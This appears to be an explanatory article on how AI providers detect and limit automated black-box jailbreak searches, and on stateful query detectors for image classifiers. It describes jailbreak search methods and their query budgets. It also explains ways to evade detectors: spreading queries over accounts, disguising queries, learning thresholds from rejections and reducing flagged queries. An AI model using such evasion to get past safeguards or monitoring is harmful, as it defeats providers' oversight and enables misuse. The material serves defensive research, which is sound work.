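# Detecting and limiting repeated queries as a defence against black-box jailbreak search

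## What trail does automated jailbreak search leave?

AI providers can detect and limit repeated queries to defend against people who use automated trial and error to get past a model's safeguards. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give such help anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but programs can now search for them. A program sends a prompt, uses the reply to choose the next one, and continues until something works or the budget runs out. Each attempt is a query to the provider's model, so the provider gets a record of the search. Providers can compare new queries with old ones, cap how many an account may send (a rate limit), ban accounts, or patch the jailbreaks they discover.

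Customers of a closed commercial model normally have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights or internal scores. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, an attack that needs only this access. In PAIR, one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts aimed at another. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also classify attackers as black-box if they practise on a surrogate model, a local stand-in for the target.

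Refusal training is one obstacle for the attacker. Many providers add a safety classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or replies and flags those it judges harmful so that they are blocked. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such classifiers against biological misuse. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that human attackers routinely get past refusal training but struggle with the classifiers. A serious attacker wants a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different harmful requests. Davies likened it to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information out of a model in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute.

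### What a search learns from each reply

A search program has to distinguish failed prompts that came close from those that didn't. If every failure looks equally bad, the program can only guess again. How much better it can do depends on what the provider sends back.

Some providers return scores along with the text, usually the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced. Strictly speaking, this is more than black-box access. A small change to the prompt can shift a score slightly, so an attacker can tell which of two refused prompts came closer to working. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) built a random-search attack that uses these scores in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They could not use it on Anthropic's Claude models, which did not expose the scores, so they jailbroke those models by other methods.

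An attacker who can't see scores can still learn from the text of the model's replies. A refusal can show what triggered it, and PAIR feeds the refusal back to the attacking model, which uses it to rewrite the prompt. The least informative reply is just "blocked" or "not blocked", which gives at most one bit of information. A search by Davies and colleagues that received only such replies needed hundreds of thousands of queries and set off many flags.

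Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, put the relation into a formula. Let *I* be the average number of bits that a reply gives away about whether the attack is succeeding, and let ε be the chance of failure the attacker will accept. The number of queries needed, *N*, then grows as

*N* ≈ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

With ε at 1%, an attacker needs about 66 queries if each reply leaks a tenth of a bit, and about 660 if each leaks a hundredth. Kaneko and Baldwin tested this on seven models, using jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack (extracting hidden instructions and recovering deleted training text). Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw scores needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full written reasoning needed a few dozen.

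For attacks that used the replies, halving the information roughly doubled the number of queries, as the formula predicts. The relation mostly disappeared for attacks that just kept paraphrasing. The theory also treats a search as inferring one hidden fact, which only loosely describes searching a vast space of possible prompts, so the measurements are better evidence here than the proof.

For a given attack method, less information per reply usually means more queries, but a better method can more than make up the difference. Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG, an attack that needs the model's weights and so gets far more information than any customer does. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and PAIR at most 90. GCG tests huge numbers of small changes to a string of text, while PAIR uses a language model that can already write ordinary persuasive text.

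### Volume, similarity and flags

Automated jailbreak search leaves three traces that a provider can look for: how many queries arrive, how similar they are to one another, and how many trigger a safeguard.

Query volume is the easiest sign to measure because nobody has to read the queries, and it exposes searches that send very many of them. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each harmful request, far more than a person would type. Volume is little help in detecting PAIR, whose few dozen queries could pass for one person's heavy use of a chatbot in an afternoon.

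The queries in a jailbreak search resemble one another because the attacker keeps asking for the same thing. Best-of-N distorts the surface of a request, but Hughes and colleagues chose alterations that leave the text intelligible and the original intent recognisable. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) develops PAIR into a method that explores several rewrites at once and discards any that drift off topic before they reach the target. The provider therefore receives requests for the same information in new words. A check for exact duplicates would miss both attacks. Best-of-N leaves the original wording partly visible, whereas detecting PAIR and Tree of Attacks requires comparing meaning. Xu and colleagues rate prompt variety as high for PAIR and Tree of Attacks and medium for Best-of-N.

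Automated search also leaves many failed prompts. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) repeated Best-of-N on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with 5,000 altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests. Of the 795,000 prompts, 26,946 worked, so about 97% failed. Failures can continue even after the attacker finds a jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful Best-of-N prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

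A failed attempt doesn't always produce a flag, though. The model may refuse without any classifier firing, or it may misread a garbled prompt and give a harmless answer. The provider can count flags only where a classifier runs, and the strongest protection may cover only a few subjects. Davies reported that, on one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

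### Query budgets then, success rates since

The table gives the budgets that the original papers reported for four well-known attacks. All are results on models from 2023 and 2024.

| Attack | What the search uses | Queries per harmful request | Success on an OpenAI model of the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (2023) | Text of the reply | At most 90; averages of 10 to 56 per success, depending on the model | 48% (GPT-4) | Chao and colleagues |
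| Tree of Attacks (2023) | Text of the reply | Averages of 11.8 to 116.2, depending on the model | 94% (GPT-4o) | Mehrotra and colleagues |
| Best-of-N (2024) | Only whether the reply was harmful | Up to 10,000 | 89% (GPT-4o) | Hughes and colleagues |
| Random search (2024) | Scores | Up to 10,000 steps, with up to 10 restarts | 100% (GPT-4o) | Andriushchenko and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Tree of Attacks and random search were tested on the same 50 requests, with GPT-4 judging success, but the PAIR and Best-of-N papers each used different requests and a different judging method. The PAIR averages leave out the requests on which the attack failed. The large budgets are also upper limits. Best-of-N found between 53% and 71% of its jailbreaks on Claude and GPT models within the first 100 tries, and a run of 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half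 the requests. Random search mostly needed a single restart.

The attacks succeed much less often on some newer models, but not on all of them. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the random-search attack worked on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none for OpenAI's o1-mini. PAIR worked on 67.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.5% for o1-mini. Other recent models were still about as vulnerable as GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, random search worked on 95% of requests and PAIR on 80%.

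Best-of-N has a success rate of only 3.5% to 4.5% in that benchmark on o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. That probably overstates how much its effectiveness has dropped. Xu and colleagues report that Best-of-N used an average of about 29,000 tokens (word fragments) per request on Llama 3 8B, which is far too few for anything close to 10,000 tries.

The measured success rate of Tree of Attacks depends heavily on the test. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 36% on GPT-4o, where Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 94%, and 17% on Claude Sonnet 4.

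The most recent figures are lower again. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran Tree of Attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when four out of five judging models agreed. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% to the later Fable 5.1. PAIR, run on part of the set, succeeded on 7.7% of requests to Opus 4.8.

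Some of the drop from 2023 comes from that stricter judging. For PAIR on Opus 4.8, the panel upheld only 15.5% of the successes claimed by the attack's own scoring model, so relying on that scorer alone would have given a success rate of roughly half. Franco also found that the successes usually came within one or two rounds of rewriting. This is more awkward for a defender, because the searches that work may leave the shortest trails.

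Universal jailbreaks have also become harder to find on some models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Neither random nor expert-guided searches found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had many. Davies reported that his team had broken every model it tried, but that one model took about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took a little over seven hours. He attributed the increase mainly to targeted work such as classifiers and extra training, and said that smarter models contributed little.

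Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N's success rate rose with the number of tries, following a smooth power law. They used the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the tested range deserve some caution.

### Judged alone, then judged together

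Suppose a model refuses a request, and a program then sends a hundred altered versions of it. Most safeguards are stateless defences, which judge each query alone. Even if a classifier blocks the first 99 versions, it checks the hundredth with no record of them. The attacker needs only one version to get through. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%.

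*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one defence on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, stopped 99.8% of single tries. An attacker with a hundred tries per request still got through on 12 requests out of 100. If every try had the same 0.2% chance of success, the figure would have been about 18, but the successes were concentrated on the easier requests. Published figures usually give the per-query rate, which can make a safeguard look nearly perfect even when an attacker who keeps trying can get past it.

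A stateful detector keeps past queries in a query store and judges new ones against them. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a stateless defence as one that decides from the current query *q*ₜ alone, and a stateful defence as one that computes *F*(*q*ₜ, *H*ₜ₋₁), where *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history before that query. When version 10 of the refused request arrives, the store already holds nine similar versions, all of them refused. The detector can block the account at that point, before the other 90 versions are sent, even if version 10 would have looked innocent on its own. Providers can also review many past interactions at once for such patterns, which is called batch-level monitoring.

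If an attacker spreads a hundred versions of a prompt over ten accounts, a store kept per account holds only ten of them. A store shared by all accounts holds all hundred, but the detector must pick them out of everyone else's traffic. Innocent users can also leave a row of similar refused queries, as when a student rewords a refused question about poisons five times. The detector needs a threshold that separates the student from the program, and where it is set largely determines the false positive rate, the share of innocent queries or users that the detector flags.

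## How do stateful detectors catch attacks on image classifiers?

Researchers first built stateful detectors to protect image classifiers, which label a picture as, say, a dog or a truck. Attackers search for adversarial examples, images that look unchanged to a person but that the model mislabels. Stateless defences had a poor record against these images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed catching the search while it was still running.

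### Why the queries look alike

An adversarial example has to meet two conditions. If *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one and *f* the classifier, then

*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and distance(*x*, *x′*) < ε

where ε limits how much the attacker may change. Chen and colleagues set ε at 0.05 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, so the attacker could shift any value by no more than 5% of its range. In most of their tests the attacker also had to get one particular wrong label, which is harder than getting any wrong label.

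An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an image would help most, but one with black-box access has to find out by sending images. Chen and colleagues assumed a service that returns only a label, and the label "dog" doesn't show how close an image came to being labelled "truck". Search programs therefore send clusters of slightly different images and compare the labels. An attack called NES uses these clusters to estimate how to change the image, makes a small change and repeats the process. Another, the Boundary Attack, starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it more like the original, checking that the label stays the same.

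Both methods produce long runs of near-identical images. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On average, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly paired photographs.

This similarity comes from the way known search methods work, and an attacker could in principle avoid it. Ali, Azad and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that only the final image has to stay close to the original, so the attacker may search in any way that leads there. The 2020 version of the Blacklight paper, by Li, Shan and colleagues, called the similarity an invariant of these attacks, but the 2022 version accepts that a future attack might not show it.

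### From query to decision

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts these detectors share. A feature extractor turns each incoming image into a compact form, such as a list of numbers or a set of hashes, and a query store keeps this form for a limited time. A similarity measure compares the new query with the stored ones, and if they are closer than a threshold, the detector rejects the query or bans the account. The classifier stays the same, so a provider can add a detector to an existing service.

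The choice of feature extractor matters because images that look alike can have very different pixel values. Rotating a photograph by a degree or two changes a large share of them, although a person would hardly notice. Chen and colleagues found that attackers could use such changes to evade a detector that compared raw pixels. Storing whole images would also take more space and keep customers' pictures for longer than necessary.

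### The 2019 detector

Chen and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Their feature extractor is a small neural network that turns each picture into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. They trained it on pairs of pictures so that a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy would get embeddings close together, while two different pictures would get embeddings at least a set distance apart.

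The detector keeps a separate store for each account. When a new query *q* arrives, it finds the *k* stored queries whose embeddings are nearest, *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, and takes the average distance:

*D*(*q*) = ( ‖*E*(*q*) − *E*(*q*₁)‖ + … + ‖*E*(*q*) − *E*(*q*ₖ)‖ ) / *k*

Here *E* is the encoder and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. The detector flags the query if *D*(*q*) falls below a threshold δ.

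Suppose that *k* is 3 and δ is 1. An account's store holds five images, at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 6 and 7 from the new one. The three nearest average (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.3, which is below δ, so the detector flags the query. If an innocent customer uploads the same photograph twice, the distances might instead be 0, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The average is then (0 + 5 + 6) / 3, or about 3.7, which is above δ, so the query passes. One close match isn't enough to trigger the detector, which protects customers who occasionally repeat a query.

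The detector needs *k* stored queries before it can judge a new one, which delays detection. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with *k* = 3 and ten queries. The detector can flag the fourth query at the earliest. It then clears the store, because a banned attacker would have to start again on a new account. It can next flag the eighth query, and the remaining two are too few for another detection. In general, *Q* queries can cause at most *Q*/(*k* + 1) detections, rounded down.

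Chen and colleagues chose *k* = 50. A larger *k* allows a higher threshold for the same number of false alarms, which forces the attacker to send more varied images, but this benefit levels off at about *k* = 50. They set the threshold so that if all of CIFAR-10's training images arrived as queries in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them, or about 50 false alarms in 50,000 images. They noted that a real service might need a lower rate.

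### Counting the cost in accounts

In this scheme the provider cancels an account at each detection, so the attacker loses one account per detection. NES and the Boundary Attack both succeeded every time. NES used an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack used 14,720 queries and set off 288. An attacker would therefore have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial image.

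Both figures amount to almost exactly one detection per 51 queries, the most the rule allows with *k* = 50. The detector caught these attacks at every opportunity, but the number of detections depends mainly on how many queries they made. Attacks have since come to need fewer queries. Four that Li and colleagues later ran on CIFAR-10 needed only about 1,000 to 1,400, though with a different measure of how far an image may change. At one ban per 51 queries, each would use 20 to 27 accounts.

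Chen and colleagues also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need if they used one account and somehow knew in advance which queries would set off the detector. The best attack they found causes 97 detections. If the store keeps queries for 100 hours and the attacker waits for it to empty each time, the attack takes more than a year. If the store keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to pay for enough unrelated queries to push the old ones out. At the prices Google then charged for image recognition, this would have raised the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500. Storage would have cost the provider at most 14 cents a month per user.

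Zheng and colleagues tried the same detector on a different attack, in which the attacker adds a single pattern to many images to make a classifier do another job, such as sorting medical scans. When the attacker built the pattern entirely through queries, the detector made 83% to 97% of the detections that the rule allows. This is some evidence that the approach can work even when the attacker uses many images, but they did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector.

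### Blacklight's shared store

Bans deter attackers only if new accounts are hard to get, and Li and colleagues argued that they are cheap. When they tested the 2019 detector and let attackers switch accounts after each ban, it flagged at most 2.1% of queries, and 85% to 100% of attacks succeeded, the same success rates as with no detector. Chen and colleagues had also reported that their unmodified attacks eventually succeeded every time, so the two papers mostly disagree about what an account costs.

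Storing queries from all accounts together would remove the benefit of switching accounts, but the 2019 detector is too slow for this because it compares each new query with every stored query. With a million stored queries, it took 12 seconds per image, while the classifier took 0.05 seconds.

Blacklight uses hashes to make the comparison fast. A cryptographic hash turns any input into a string that looks random, and the smallest change to the input produces a completely different string. Hashing a whole image would therefore catch only exact copies. Blacklight instead hashes many small, overlapping pieces of the image. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 colour values, it works like this:

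1. It adds a secret random offset to each value and rounds the result into coarse bands, which removes most tiny changes.
2. It lays the values out in a line, slides a window of 20 values along it one step at a time, and hashes the contents of each of the 3,053 windows together with another secret value.
3. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It flags the query if more than 25 of those 50 hashes also appear in the fingerprint of any one stored query.

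Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, and on average about a third of one hash in the fingerprint, so an image with a few small changes still matches. The detector can look up each hash directly instead of searching the whole store. With a million stored fingerprints, the check took 4 to 8 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image, and the fingerprints took up about 2 gigabytes.

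Because one match is enough, Blacklight can flag the second query of an attack, while the 2019 detector cannot flag one before the 51st. In the 2020 version of the paper, Li and colleagues tested five attacks. Blacklight usually detected them within 2 to 6 queries, but the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, even though the attackers kept going. Between 78% and 100% of persistent attacks had succeeded against the 2019 detector.

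The 2022 version tested eight attacks on four classifiers, with similar results. On average, Blacklight detected seven of the attacks after 2 to 8 queries and the Boundary Attack after 18 to 42. It flagged more than 96% of all queries in those seven attacks, and again none succeeded.

The slowdown from rejected queries doesn't fully explain the attacks' zero success rate. One of the faster attacks needed about 1,200 answers on CIFAR-10, and Blacklight let through about 3% of its queries. If those answers had been as useful as any others, the attack would have finished after about 42,000 queries, well within the limit. The queries that got through were probably those least like earlier ones, which are also the least useful to a search that moves in small steps.

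Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against an attack that searches for a universal patch, a small pattern that makes a classifier mislabel many different images. The patch is the closest thing in their paper to a universal jailbreak. Blacklight detected the attack after an average of 8 to 14 queries and stopped every attempt, but this was the only attack of its kind that they knew of.

Blacklight also has a version for text, which was tested on a classifier that judges film reviews. It replaces each word with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then rounds and hashes these as it would pixels. Without a defence, three attacks that make small changes to a sentence succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. Blacklight caught each attack at the second query and cut its success rate to 0%, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. Those attacks leave most of the sentence in place,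 but PAIR rewrites whole prompts, which could leave few runs of words for the hashes to match.

### Bans, rejections and false alarms

Later detectors combined these parts in other ways. *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) used a shared store like Blacklight's but a different hash, which smooths the picture and then summarises the texture of each block. *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues) applied stateful detection to a classifier that detects malicious software on industrial devices, and reported a detection rate of 93.1%. Feng and colleagues call this last method IIoT-SDA and compare the four detectors as follows.

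| Detector | Query store | Form in which it stores a query | Nearest stored queries it compares | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2019) | Per account | Learned embedding | 50 | Ban the account |
| Blacklight | Shared | Hashes of pixel windows | 1 | Reject the query |
| PIHA | Shared | Hash of the picture's appearance | 1 | Reject the query |
| IIoT-SDA | Per account | Learned embedding | 11 | Reject the query |

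Banning an account is a heavy penalty for a false alarm. If a detector flagged each innocent query independently at a rate of 0.1%, a customer who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of being banned. If the detector only rejected the flagged queries, the same customer would lose one answer on average. Real false alarms would fall more heavily on the minority of customers who send many similar images.

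Rejection works only if the detector flags nearly every query in the attack. The 2019 detector flags at most one in 51, so rejecting only those queries would hardly slow an attacker. Li and colleagues also considered sending attackers false answers, but decided against it because plausible false answers take more computation and the provider would have to avoid accidentally revealing real ones.

A shared store holds more innocent images, so a new query is more likely to resemble one by chance. Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the standard test sets. It rose to 0.37% when Li and colleagues sent a million ImageNet photographs without clearing the store, and to 1.74% on frames from YouTube videos. A standard hash that tolerates larger changes flagged more than 10% of Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

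Those tests on Flickr photographs and video frames left out exact duplicates, which Blacklight would always flag because a single match with an earlier query is enough to trigger it. About 1.3% of the collected Flickr photographs were exact copies of others. An image classifier's provider could handle exact copies separately by repeating its earlier answer, which would give an attacker no new information.

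A shared store also fills up faster, and Li and colleagues assumed a provider would clear it every day or two. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next clearing. With one clearing a day, the fastest attack they tested would have taken 1,092 days, or about three years.

### Disguising the queries

Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack they called query blinding. The attacker disguises each image before sending it, so that the stored versions no longer resemble one another, and then infers the real image's label from the label of the disguised one. They tried simple disguises, such as brightness changes, and a neural network trained to produce disguises. The table gives some of their results, along with the maximum possible number of detections at one per 51 queries.

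| Attack on the 2019 detector | Success rate | Average queries | Detections | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, no disguise | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | about 6,377 |
| NES, brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | about 264 |
| NES, stronger brightness | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | about 480 |
| NES, trained disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | about 263 |
| Boundary Attack, no disguise | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | about 288 |
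| Boundary Attack, trained disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | about 670 |

Changing the brightness did not hide the attack, since the detector still flagged it as often as its rule allowed. The disguised NES attacks lost fewer accounts than the original mainly because Chen and colleagues had also made them sample fewer images at each step. The trained disguise partly worked, avoiding well over half of the possible detections, but the attack still lost 97 accounts per adversarial image.

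Chen and colleagues had reasons to think that their detector withstood query blinding. A disguise strong enough to hide the similarity between queries also makes the labels less reliable, so the search needs more queries and the detector has more chances to catch it. They had also trained the encoder to ignore the kinds of change that the simple disguises make. Against the trained disguise, the detector made 97 detections with the encoder, compared with 12 for a detector that compared raw pixels.

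The encoder was secret as well, so an attacker could not check in advance whether two images would count as similar. The only clue was whether an account got banned. Chen and colleagues calculated that each ban could reveal at most about 5.6 bits, and that learning enough about the encoder would probably take thousands of accounts. The provider could reduce what each ban revealed by delaying it.

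They were confident only about services that return a label without scores. When the classifier also returned scores, a form of query blinding let NES succeed against the detector. An attack that ran partly on a surrogate model set off only 82 detections, but it succeeded just 14% of the time and on an easier task. Neither this detector nor Blacklight can catch an attack built entirely offline.

Li and colleagues disguised queries by adding noise or by shifting, rotating and enlarging the images. Some of these attacks would have succeeded without a defence, and Blacklight detected all of them, though with only 20 runs per setting. In a harder test, they gave the attacker all of Blacklight's main settings except its secret random values. The attacker could then evade detection, but only by changing each image so much that the labels no longer guided the search, and no attack succeeded. In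 a related test, the attacker had to work out the settings by sending queries. The success rate reached 25% when Blacklight ran without its secret offset and was 0% with it.

Blacklight detected attacks less reliably when the attacker could change the final image more. With ε, the limit on that change, at four times its usual value, Blacklight detected only 40% of runs for each of two of the five attacks tested on CIFAR-10. Lowering the match threshold from 25 hashes to 15 raised detection of one of them, the Boundary Attack, to 95%, at a false positive rate of 0.74%, but detection of the other stayed at 40%.

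Li and colleagues also simulated much shorter attacks by sampling queries from real ones. Blacklight detected at least 89% of runs cut to 50 queries. When runs were cut to ten queries, the detection rate ranged from 31% to 100% depending on the attack. The ten-query result matters for jailbreak search because PAIR can succeed within ten or so queries.

In all of these tests, the detector's designers also designed the attacks. They paid less attention to what an attacker could learn from the detector's responses. The 2019 scheme bans an attacker only after at least 51 queries and may delay the ban, but Blacklight rejects a query immediately, so the attacker learns that this particular image was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues later used such responses to defeat all four detectors.

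## Do the image detectors survive attackers who adapt?

Feng and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know which detector a service runs, or whether it runs one at all. They kept the detector on throughout and ran six existing attacks on 100 images per setting, with a limit of 100,000 queries per image. Against the detectors that reject queries, they adapted the attacks to learn from the service's responses. For every detector and every set of images, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more.

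The adapted attacks worked because each visible rejection reveals something about the detector. After enough responses, an attacker can roughly estimate how varied the queries must be to avoid detection. Attackers using query blinding had no such feedback.

The table shows results for Blacklight, which had stopped all six attacks in their original form, and for the 2019 detector, which bans accounts. Query counts are averages over the successful attacks.

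| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | Accounts used against the 2019 detector, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540 queries) | 100% (10,551) | 18 |
| Square | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 21 |
| QEBA | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 19 |
| SurFree | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 3 |
| Boundary Attack | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 14 |

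On CIFAR-10, NES's success rate against Blacklight rose from 0% to 99%. The attack needed only about 640 more queries than the roughly 900 it needs without a detector. When Feng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on 1,000 images, the six success rates ranged from 83% to 99%.

Blacklight held up better on the larger ImageNet photographs, at least when the service returned only labels and the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. NES and Square can't run in that setting because they use the classifier's scores. The best of the other four attacks, which need only labels, succeeded half the time and took tens of thousands of queries.

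Attackers beat the 2019 detector more simply, by running their usual attacks and moving to a new account after each ban. Between 98% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. Attacks had become much shorter since Chen and colleagues tested the detector. The Boundary Attack, for example, used up 14 accounts instead of 288, though partly because any wrong label counted as success for this version.

Feng and colleagues estimated that beating a detector adds $1 to $18 to the cost of each adversarial image, based on cloud service prices of about $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The highest figure is for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. An attacker who did not adapt could spend more than $100 on 100,000 queries and still fail.

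Some attacks get past Blacklight undetected. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, report that Blacklight detected their attack 0% of the time, though it caught most older attacks every time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, also report a detection rate of 0%. Hiding rejections from the attacker would not have stopped these attacks, because they triggered none.

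Feng and colleagues also tried their approach on text, which is closer to jailbreak search. Blacklight stopped an ordinary word-substitution attack on a film-review classifier, but an adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time, changing 20% of the words on average. They call this result preliminary, and they tested a classifier with a fixed set of labels rather than a chatbot.

### Counting flags instead of queries

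The estimate of $1 to $18 prices every query the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is misleading for services that filter prohibited content, such as a social network that bans nudity. There, a flagged query is an image that the filter judges prohibited, whether or not it resembles an earlier one. Uploading an ordinary picture costs a user almost nothing, but a flagged picture can lead to a suspension or a ban. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

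cost = *Q*(total) × *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged)

where *Q*(total) counts all queries, *Q*(flagged) counts the flagged ones, *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query and *c*(flagged) is the much larger extra cost of a flag.

Attack designers had been trying to reduce only the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five existing attacks on ImageNet, treating each picture's original class as prohibited. At least half of each attack's queries would have set off the filter, including 84% of the Boundary Attack's.

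They then redesigned several attacks to cause fewer flags, and tried one on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack typically needed 225 queries and caused 172 flags. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, 38% more, but caused only 79 flags. If one flag is as bad for the attacker as 1,000 ordinary queries, the original attack is equivalent to about 172,000 queries and the redesigned version to about 79,000, less than half as many.

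Debenedetti and colleagues think a flagged query might cost an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photographs in one album. At seven flags per account, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the quieter one 12.

The stealthiest attack of another type cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while sending roughly 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That trade-off could make sense against a filter that counts only violations. However, these attacks were never tested against a stateful detector or a strict rate limit. The extra queries would give a stateful detector more evidence and would reach a rate limit sooner.

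The same distinction matters for jailbreak search, because a prompt that a safety classifier blocks can count against an account, unlike an innocent-looking one. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest measuring a defence by how many flags an attacker must trigger before succeeding.

### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

When attackers make their queries less alike, a defender can lower the similarity needed to flag them. Feng and colleagues tried this with Blacklight. The stricter threshold raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because the attackers spaced their queries further apart.

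Other adjustments did little better. NES still succeeded 99% of the time with one replacement for Blacklight's image hash and 96% with another. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, attacks still succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time, and a combined detector also raises the false alarms of both. A provider could hide rejections by returning random labels, but an attacker might recognise these from the pattern of answers. A customer who sent the same unaltered photograph twice could also get a wrong label.

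Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, set out the problem mathematically. Their detector turns each image *x* into features *H*(*x*), and flags a query if its features lie within a distance τ of an earlier query's. A larger τ catches more attack queries and also more innocent ones. They make three main assumptions:

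- The attacker adds random noise δ to an image, drawing the change to each value from a bell curve with standard deviation β.
- The features roughly preserve distances. If two images are a distance *r* apart, their features are between *K*ₗ*r* and *K*ᵤ*r* apart, for fixed numbers *K*ₗ and *K*ᵤ.
- A false positive means that two unrelated natural images have features within τ of each other.

By the second assumption, the detector can catch a noisy query only if the size of the noise, ‖δ‖, is at most τ/*K*ₗ. The false positive rate, FPR, also limits τ. If *M* is the average distance between two natural images, τ can be at most *K*ᵤ*M*/(1 − FPR). Putting the two limits together gives

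detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (*K*ᵤ/*K*ₗ) × *M* / (1 − FPR)

Accepting more false alarms raises this ceiling, and noisier queries lower it. But because *K*ᵤ/*K*ₗ and 1/(1 − FPR) are both at least 1, the ceiling stays close to 100% until the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated photographs. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increases the right-hand side of the inequality inside the probability by only about 0.9%. The formula therefore gives the direction of the trade-off but is little help in estimating its size in practice. Blacklight and PIHA also violate the second assumption, as Hooda and colleagues acknowledge, because a hash can jump when an image changes slightly.

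Their experiments are more informative. They measured false alarms on samples of up to a million images and detection on 100 images with added noise. For both detectors, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more legitimate ones, and noisier queries worsened this trade-off. On ImageNet, both detectors performed poorly once the noise level β passed 0.01, which is 1% of the range of a colour value.

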